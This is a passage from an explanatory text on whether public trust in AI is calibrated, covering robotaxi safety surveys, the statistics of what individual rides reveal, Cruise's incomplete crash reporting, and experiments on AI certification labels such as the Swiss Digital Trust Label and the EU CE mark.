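People have therefore become better at recognising what full automation is, but not more confident in it. Fewer than one in four were comfortable riding in a fully self-driving vehicle.

Meanwhile, the evidence on safety has grown. An earlier comparison, published by Waymo's researchers in 2024, covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes. The estimate has barely changed since, but it is now based on 38 times as many miles. Anyone who has followed the evidence should be considerably more certain than in 2024 that Waymo's cars seldom hurt people on city streets.

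The flat index suggests that public trust has not risen with Waymo's record, but the comparison is loose because the index also covers trucks and privately owned cars, and most of the people surveyed live where Waymo doesn't operate. Of those surveyed, 51% worried about how self-driving vehicles handle conditions such as bad weather and heavy traffic. The worry about weather is sensible for a driver in Minnesota, since Waymo's record includes almost no driving in snow.

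Respondents' trust also varied by use, with 54% having high trust in a self-driving vehicle for collecting food but only 31% for transporting children. The car's safety doesn't depend on what it carries, but it's reasonable to want stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm.

None of these questions measures whether trust is calibrated, because none is about how often people think robotaxis crash. A question in J.D. Power's 2023 survey came closer. *Most Consumers Not Embracing Robotaxis in Their Community* reports that nearly 60% of both riders and non-riders in Phoenix and San Francisco did not think a robotaxi drove any better than a human. Judged by the crash figures for Waymo, that view is too pessimistic. But the survey also covered Cruise, a competitor whose crash rate outsiders could not calculate, and driving well involves more than avoiding crashes. People who thought robotaxis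 drove worse complained of abrupt and unnecessary stops.

### Do rides build trust?

People who have taken a robotaxi are far more confident about riding in one than people who have not. J.D. Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024) reports confidence of 76% among riders in five cities, 34% among people in those cities who had only seen them, and 20% among people elsewhere in the country without robotaxi experience. The company sees this as a sign that experience is a main driver of trust.

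*5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a similar gap in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. Of those who had taken a ride, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable in a driverless car, compared with 5% of those who had not. Among all adults, 71% would be uncomfortable. Only 5% had ever ridden in one, so the riders' figure comes from roughly 250 people.

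Neither survey shows that the ride caused the confidence, because riders choose to ride. People who already trusted robotaxis may have been more likely to take one, so riders could report high confidence even if the ride changed no one's opinion.

| | Take a ride | Don't take a ride | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 76 | 180 | 256 |
| Not confident | 24 | 720 | 744 |
| Share who are confident | 76% | 20% | 26% |

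This town has exactly the gap J.D. Power found, although no ride has changed anybody's mind. The gap arises only because confident people are about nine times as likely to book a ride (30% against 3%). That difference is large but plausible, since people who are afraid of driverless cars have an obvious reason not to ride in them.

The 34% figure for non-riders in the same cities is a better comparison because it removes some differences between robotaxi cities and the rest of the country. The gap between people who chose to ride and people who did not is still 42 points.

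J.D. Power's 2023 survey provides some evidence that rides affect trust. Among riders, 47% said they gained trust during a ride, 51% said they kept an already high level of trust, and 2% said they lost some. But J.D. Power asked them afterwards, and people who have just enjoyed a novelty may remember having been more nervous than they were. The survey also had only 408 respondents, including non-riders.

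Surveying the same people before and after a ride would avoid relying on their memory. A randomised experiment would be better. Researchers could recruit people willing to try a robotaxi, give a random half of them a free ride now and the rest a ride next month, and survey everyone in between. Any difference between the groups would be due to the ride. The experiment would still show the effect only on people willing to ride, and many of the 43% of Americans who told Pew they would be "not at all" comfortable would presumably refuse to take part.

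### What a hundred safe rides can tell a passenger

If rides do build trust, Siau and Wang would count that as a success for trialability. But a passenger's trust is warranted only if a worse car would have produced less of it, and a car more prone to serious crashes would almost certainly have produced just as much.

If a car has r serious crashes per mile, then

chance of no serious crash in m miles = e^(−r × m)

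where e is about 2.718. Assume that each ride is 5 miles long, so 100 rides cover 500 miles.

| Car | Serious crashes per million miles | Chance of 100 rides without one |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as Waymo's record | 0.011 | 99.999% |
| As safe as human drivers | 0.21 | 99.99% |
| Ten times as dangerous as human drivers | 2.1 | 99.9% |

A passenger in the most dangerous of these cars would almost always have the same experience as a passenger in the safest. Suppose someone thinks a robotaxi is equally likely to be the first kind of car or the third. After 100 rides without a serious crash, their estimate of the chance that it is the safer one should rise only from 50% to 50.03%. If they feel certain by then, their certainty comes far more from the comfort of the rides than from evidence of safety.

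A tester needs about 3 ÷ 0.21, or 14.3 million, miles without a serious crash to establish with 95% confidence that a car has fewer of them than human drivers. Someone taking two 5-mile rides a day would need about 3,900 years to travel that far. A large fleet can do it in weeks, so its pooled record is informative even though one rider's experience is not. Over 271.3 million miles, the three cars in the table would have about 3, 58 and 580 serious crashes, differences large enough to tell the cars apart.

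Passengers will notice common faults, such as braking for shadows or getting stuck at junctions, within a few trips. A system that drives badly all the time may well also crash more often, so passengers can learn to avoid a terrible robotaxi, but they can't tell a fairly safe one from an extremely safe one.

Faults that depend on unusual situations are just as hard for riders to notice. Riders in J.D. Power's 2024 study gave robotaxis 8.36 out of 10 for obeying traffic laws, one of the highest ratings for any feature, but most had probably never been in one as it approached a school bus with its lights flashing. A rider is also unlikely to see a fault at a closed freeway lane, since Waymo's entire fleet of about 4,500 cars had 11 reported incidents there in 40 days.

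News coverage creates the opposite problem for people who don't ride. A video of one robotaxi trying to pass the police can reach millions, while few people film uneventful trips. In 2023, 81% of non-riders wanted to hear about other people's experiences before taking a ride, but a friend's 20 safe trips are no better as evidence than 20 of the passenger's own. Riders and non-riders both need figures pooled across many trips, and most of those come from the companies.

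### Cruise's incomplete account

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, but its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and made it pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

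Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, when the company began briefing officials and journalists. In public, Cruise emphasised that a human driver had hit the woman first, and it left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA. California's DMV complained that the video Cruise had shown its officials ended when the car first stopped. Cruise insisted it had played the whole recording.

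The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to show the full video but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it. The staff had relied on the video to show the dragging and had not mentioned it aloud. The firm found no evidence of a plan to deceive regulators, but blamed poor leadership and hostility toward them.

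On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it judged that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country two days later. In 2024 it paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. It paid another $500,000 that year in a settlement with federal prosecutors, and admitted submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

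The collision alone was weak evidence of how often Cruise's cars hurt people. A human driver had started it, and Cruise could change the software that made the car pull over, as it did in a recall that November. Cruise's incomplete account of the collision did more lasting damage because it gave regulators a reason to doubt the company's other reports.

Omitting a crash matters more when a company has driven fewer miles. If Waymo had left three serious crashes out of its figures, its advantage over human drivers would fall from 95% to 90%. It would have to have left out about 55 to be no safer than human drivers. But a new company with 5 million miles would expect only about one serious crash at the human rate, and by leaving it out, the company could report none. Honest reporting therefore matters most when a company is new, which is also when the public has the least other evidence.

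The affair's effect on public trust is less clear. J.D. Power's national index was slightly higher in 2024 than in 2023, and its 2024 robotaxi study still described Cruise as an industry leader. The officials who withdrew the permits had lost confidence in the company, but these surveys show no general loss of confidence in driverless cars among Americans.

Some evidence about robotaxi crashes can be checked without relying on the operator. Injured people file insurance claims and police officers write their own reports, which would make it hard to hide 55 serious crashes. Mileage is harder to check because companies don't have to disclose it to NHTSA, though Waymo does so voluntarily. IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes between 2021 and 2024 that were serious enough for a police report, but without the mileage it couldn't tell whether that number was high or low.

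## Certification labels and seals

A certification label means that an outside body has checked a system against stated criteria, so people who see the label don't have to repeat the work. Few robotaxi passengers, for example, will compare a company's crash reports with insurance claims and police records themselves. Shoppers already use such labels to choose organic food and energy-efficient fridges.

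A certification label can help people choose between systems. This would make their trust more accurate overall, but only if certified systems are better at the task than uncertified ones and people understand what the certifier checked. The label can't help anyone decide which of a system's outputs to doubt, because it is the same for all of them.

### The Swiss Digital Trust Label

The Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation, created a label for digital services, including those that use AI. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) describes how a company earned it at the time. The company volunteered for an audit and first discussed its scope with outside auditors. They checked the service against 35 criteria and reported on each one, and a separate committee of auditing experts reviewed the report. The company had to fix any failures,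 for example by changing its privacy policy, before it got the label. The label lasted three years, with two audits during that period.

| Category | Criteria | Example of what the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 12 | Encrypt data as it travels |
| Data protection | 8 | Take responsibility for managing data properly |
| Reliability | 9 | Keep the service running |
| Fair user interaction | 6 | Treat users equally, without using data to charge some of them more |

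"Reliability" here mainly concerns whether the service stays available, and a chatbot that is always available can still give wrong answers. Of the 12 laypeople whom Scharowski and colleagues interviewed, one wanted a criterion to show that an AI had been right 99% of the time rather than 80%, and some thought that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

The interviews also suggest that people misread the categories. The security criteria covered what 11 of the 12 interviewees had expected, but the criteria for fair user interaction did so for only two. Someone who sees the word "fair" on a hiring tool may assume that auditors have compared its decisions on men and women.

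### The European CE mark

The European Union's AI Act uses the CE mark, which manufacturers have long put on toys and electrical goods to declare that the products meet EU requirements. Before selling a high-risk AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, a company must complete a conformity assessment. It must show that it manages risks, uses suitable data, documents the system and allows for human oversight. The system must also reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The company then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark.

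*Towards the Certification of AI based Systems* (Denzel et al., 2024) explains that certain systems for sectors such as healthcare, transport and energy need a certificate from a designated third party before they can go on the EU market. But the EU AI Act lets companies assess most hiring and credit systems themselves. The CE mark can therefore mean either that an independent body has examined a medical device or that a software company has examined its own hiring tool.

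The Act became law in August 2024. Under its original text, the rules were to apply from August 2026 to high-risk uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to AI inside products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Under the later dates, a missing CE mark on a hiring tool in 2026 would not indicate a fault.

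Even a thorough assessment may focus more on how a company works than on how well its system performs. Fresz et al., who summarise two studies of practitioners, expect AI certification to rely mainly on analysing the processes companies use to build their systems. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 already works this way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several other companies hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which show that they have a process for identifying and managing AI risks. The think tank CEPA points out that such a certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers will be accurate.

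*AI Certification*, a review of existing programmes and proposals, warns of two common failures. Companies may display a certification symbol without meeting its requirements, or a programme may not achieve its goals even when companies comply. As an example of the first, Scharowski and colleagues mention products that carry the CE mark although their manufacturers did not follow EU standards. Even if every company follows the rules, a label can mislead people who take it as proof of accuracy when auditors checked only data protection.

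### When a label is good evidence

Suppose 100 hiring tools are on sale, 60 of them accurate and 40 inaccurate. An accuracy audit passes 80% of the accurate tools and 20% of the inaccurate ones. A data-protection audit passes half of each group, because in this example good data protection is unrelated to accuracy.

| Scheme | Labelled tools that are accurate | Unlabelled tools that are accurate |
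|---|---|---|
| Accuracy audit of every tool | 48 of 56 (86%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |
| Accuracy audit of the half that volunteer | 24 of 28 (86%) | 36 of 72 (50%) |
| Data-protection audit of every tool | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |

In the second row, accurate and inaccurate tools are equally likely to be submitted for an audit. The label is as informative as in the first row, but a missing label is much weaker evidence that a tool is inaccurate, because most unlabelled tools have never been audited. In the third row, an employer would be wrong to expect labelled tools to choose better candidates.

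Most experiments on labels cannot distinguish these cases because they use imaginary systems, which have no real accuracy to compare with people's trust. If people trust an imaginary hiring tool more because it has a label, the added trust could be sensible under the first scheme or mistaken under the third.

### More trust in imaginary systems

Scharowski and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey of 302 people, representative of the Swiss population in age and gender. Each person chose one low-stakes use of AI (recommending music, planning a route or comparing prices) and one high-stakes use (diagnosing an illness, screening job applicants or approving loans). They rated both from 0 to 100, learned about the Swiss label, and then rated both again, assuming the AI had earned the label.

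| Rating | Without label | With label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.6 |

All four increases were statistically significant. But even with a label, people trusted high-stakes AI less than they trusted low-stakes AI without one. Only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI.

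Participants could easily guess what the researchers were looking for, because they rated the same AI twice and only the label changed. Nobody gave a second rating without the label, so the survey can't show how much of the increase came from participants wanting to give the expected answer. The label's owner also contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards recruiting participants, although the researchers report that they designed and analysed the study independently.

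One worrying result from the survey is that 71% of participants said a label would make them more willing to follow an AI's decisions or recommendations. Because the label is the same for every recommendation, they would presumably accept more wrong ones as well as more right ones.

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of repeated ratings. De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, asked people to imagine applying for a job at a company that used an invented AI system, "MyJob", to decide whom to interview. Some saw a label for trustworthy AI and others did not. A simple version of the label showed only that the system was certified, while a detailed version also listed the European Commission's seven guidelines for trustworthy AI. In the third study, some participants considered an invented music service instead.

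The researchers used seven-point scales to measure cognitive trust, a judgement of the system's competence, and affective trust, which concerned its goodwill and integrity.

| Study | People | Label compared with no label | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | Simple | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| 2 | 232 in all | Simple | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
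| 2 | | Detailed | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| 3 | 846 | Detailed | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |

The figures for the first two studies are adjusted for how well people said they understood AI, while those for the third are unadjusted differences between group averages. Labels raised trust every time, but by widely varying amounts. The detailed label raised cognitive trust more than three times as much in the second study as in the third. The first two studies recruited people with an average age of about 28 through social media and direct messages. The third used a sample chosen to resemble the British population, so its effect of a little under one point is probably the best guide to how the public would respond.

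The affective scale included the statement "MyJob cares about my well-being". An audit could show that a company handles applications properly, but it could hardly show that the company's software cares about applicants. The increase on this scale suggests that people treat a label as a general sign of goodness, beyond what the certifier checked.

The third study found no sign that labels worked better when the stakes were high, but the Swiss survey found that labels raised ratings more for high-stakes uses. One likely reason is that the Swiss participants already rated low-stakes AI highly, which left less room for an increase.

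### When people don't trust the issuer

Labels did not raise trust in every experiment. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (*In seal we trust?*, 2024) tested "trust seals" for AI in a preregistered online experiment. The seals generally had no effect on people's trust in the AI system, but trust increased among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

This may help explain the different results. In de Almeida and colleagues' third study, the label's description mentioned a specialised foundation, a panel of experts and criteria from a European Commission group. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of a label and favourable information about its issuer. People who see an unfamiliar seal on a website often have no such information.

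The link with trust in the issuer may also arise because people who trust an institution they know little about are more trusting in general, and so more easily reassured about AI. A stronger test would show people the same seal, randomly attributed to either a respected issuer or a dubious one. If they trusted the AI more when the issuer was respected, they would at least be taking into account who issued the seal. The accuracy of their trust would still depend on whether respected issuers were better at testing AI.

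Participants found seals for verification of the AI system the hardest to understand, yet verification was what they most wanted a seal to cover. Better explanations might help, but they would also make a seal less of a shortcut.

### What people assume about unlabelled products

Labels can also change how people judge products that don't have one. In de Almeida and colleagues' third study, each participant rated two invented systems. One group rated a labelled system first and then an unlabelled one, while the other group rated two unlabelled systems. Every unlabelled system came with a statement that it had not been certified.

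People who had seen a labelled system rated their cognitive trust in the unlabelled one at 3.92 on average, compared with 4.21 in the other group. Their intention to use it was also lower, at 3.03 against 3.32. The small drop in affective trust could easily be due to chance.

This reaction could improve calibration if uncertified systems are usually worse, as in the first hiring scheme. Under a voluntary scheme, the same reaction would often be unfair to a good system from a small company that couldn't afford an audit. The experiment can't show which applies to real AI. It may also overstate the effect in ordinary life, because shops seldom post notices about certificates a product lacks.

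A label with several grades could make bad products easier to identify. *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) tested one that looked like a traffic light. The 100 participants living in Germany or Austria saw pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Each product had a green, yellow or red label for high, intermediate or low trustworthiness, or no label at all. Half the products also came with an advertising slogan.

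Trust, acceptance and intention to use rose with the grade, and people were willing to pay more for products with better grades. The slogans had no effect. People who rated their own knowledge of AI higher reacted more strongly to differences between grades.

Participants rated unlabelled products much like those with a yellow label. Pfeuffer calls this a bias, since participants knew nothing about how trustworthy the unlabelled products were. But a middling estimate is reasonable for someone who has no information and thinks good and bad products are about equally common. In the experiment it was the best available guess, because the label was unrelated to the product.

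In a real market, manufacturers would know their grades and could choose whether to show them. A company with a red grade would gain by hiding it if customers then treated the product as yellow. Customers should therefore be suspicious of a missing label, but the experiment suggests they might not be. This risk supports Pfeuffer's call for compulsory labels better than the claim of bias does, because a compulsory scheme would stop companies from hiding bad grades.

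Pfeuffer is more relevant to calibration than the experiments with a single mark, because good grades raised trust and bad grades lowered it. If the grades were accurate, people who followed them would trust better products more. But Pfeuffer assigned the grades at random and deliberately set no thresholds for them, because there is no agreed way to calculate such a score. The experiment shows that people can interpret traffic-light grades, but leaves open whether anyone could produce grades worth following.

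A single grade also hides differences that matter for particular uses. A voice assistant that protects privacy very well but often misunderstands instructions might get a yellow grade overall. A customer who cares mainly about privacy might then trust it too little, while one who needs it to call for help might trust it too much.

### When a certified system makes mistakes

Researchers can test whether a label makes trust more accurate only if people can see the system succeed and fail. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) criticize researchers for often judging calibration from general trust ratings without objective evidence of performance. In their experiment, 418 people in Britain evaluated 15 cases with an AI that classified skin lesions, and the design separated people's prior expectations from the performance they experienced.

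OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of a 2026 conference paper, describes an online study in which 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. The researchers compared certified with uncertified systems and reliable with unreliable ones. They measured trust and vigilance (how closely people meant to watch for mistakes) before and after use.

| Before use | Certified | Uncertified |
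|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.53 | 3.19 |
| Vigilance | 3.67 | 3.87 |

Certification therefore made people somewhat less watchful before they had any experience of the system. That is reasonable if the certifier has tested how well the system identifies bacteria. If the certificate covers only data protection, it makes people less careful about a risk that nobody has checked.

After people had used the AI, its reliability was the strongest predictor of both trust and vigilance, and certification no longer had a direct effect on either. This means experience can correct a first impression, but only if users can notice errors. A rejected job applicant, for example, may never learn that a hiring tool made one.

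Certification still had an indirect effect on trust. A certified system that performed badly fell further short of people's expectations than an equally bad uncertified one, and this greater disappointment was associated with lower trust. Hunsicker and colleagues had looked for a similar reaction when the explanation of an applicant's score contradicted the applicant's CV. A certificate may bring customers to a company with an unreliable product, but they may then leave more disappointed than they would have been without it.

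Users are right to lose trust in an unreliable system, but it is harder to judge whether they should lose more trust because it was certified. If the certificate doesn't cover accuracy, two systems that make the same mistakes deserve the same trust. If it reflects a large and careful accuracy test, the certified system deserves more, because a few bad results in a short session are weaker evidence than hundreds of test cases. Disappointed users may be right to doubt the certifier, but the system's failures on this task are no reason to doubt its data protection.

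The study also found that people followed correct advice from an unreliable system more often if the system was certified. OwnYourAI describes this as more appropriate reliance, but the measure was RAIR, which also rises when people follow more advice whether or not it is correct. Showing that certification helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice would also require a figure for RSR.

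Of these label experiments, this one is the best suited to testing calibration, because its systems had a real level of performance. But the certificate did not depend on that performance, since reliable and unreliable systems could both have one. A further experiment could certify only systems that pass an accuracy test, let people choose which system to use, and measure how often they choose the better one and catch its mistakes.

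### Who should certify, and how often

People mostly want somebody other than the company to award a label. Scharowski and colleagues asked an open question about this, and 49% of the answers named government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. The interviewees wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they examined. That is hard to arrange when companies pay for their own audits, as they often do in other industries, because an auditor who fails too many clients may lose business.

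The preference for outside assessors conflicts with the AI Act's rules, which let companies assess their own hiring and credit systems. A person who sees a CE mark on a hiring tool may assume that a public authority approved it, and might then trust the tool more than they would if they knew how the company obtained the mark.

Asked who should certify AI, one interviewee in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) answered "quite democratically, the users". Users can report whether a system is slow or confusing, but Arena's voters can prefer a wrong answer, and borrowers can't see whether a credit model treats other borrowers fairly. Another interviewee distinguished trust in AI in general from trust in a label about a model's performance. A user vote might be a fair measure of general trust but a poor substitute for the tests behind a performance label.

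OwnYourAI also summarises interviews with 15 experts and 15 lay users about certification. Both groups wanted independent certifiers, and both thought that high-risk systems should face compulsory certification, tests in real conditions and stronger government oversight. Lay users thought a yearly check was enough, while the experts wanted one after every update.

The experts' view fits how companies develop AI. Suppose a company updates its system every month. Over the three years of a Swiss label, it would release 36 versions, and auditors would examine three, one before the award and two afterwards. Any of the other 33 could be less accurate than the version that earned the label. Fully auditing every version would be slow and expensive, so certifiers might reserve full audits for major changes and repeat a fixed set of tests after smaller ones. They could also withdraw the label as soon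 as a new version failed.

For AI that supports human decisions, such as medical diagnoses, the experts wanted certifiers to test the person and the AI together. A test of the AI alone can misstate how accurate people are when they use it. In the example of 100 answers, the AI was right 80 times, while Anna was right 74 times with its help and Ben 86 times. If those answers were diagnoses, a certificate based on the AI alone would overstate the accuracy Anna's patients could expect, and one based on people like Ben would overstate it more. Certifiers would therefore have to choose test users who resemble the doctors who will use the system.
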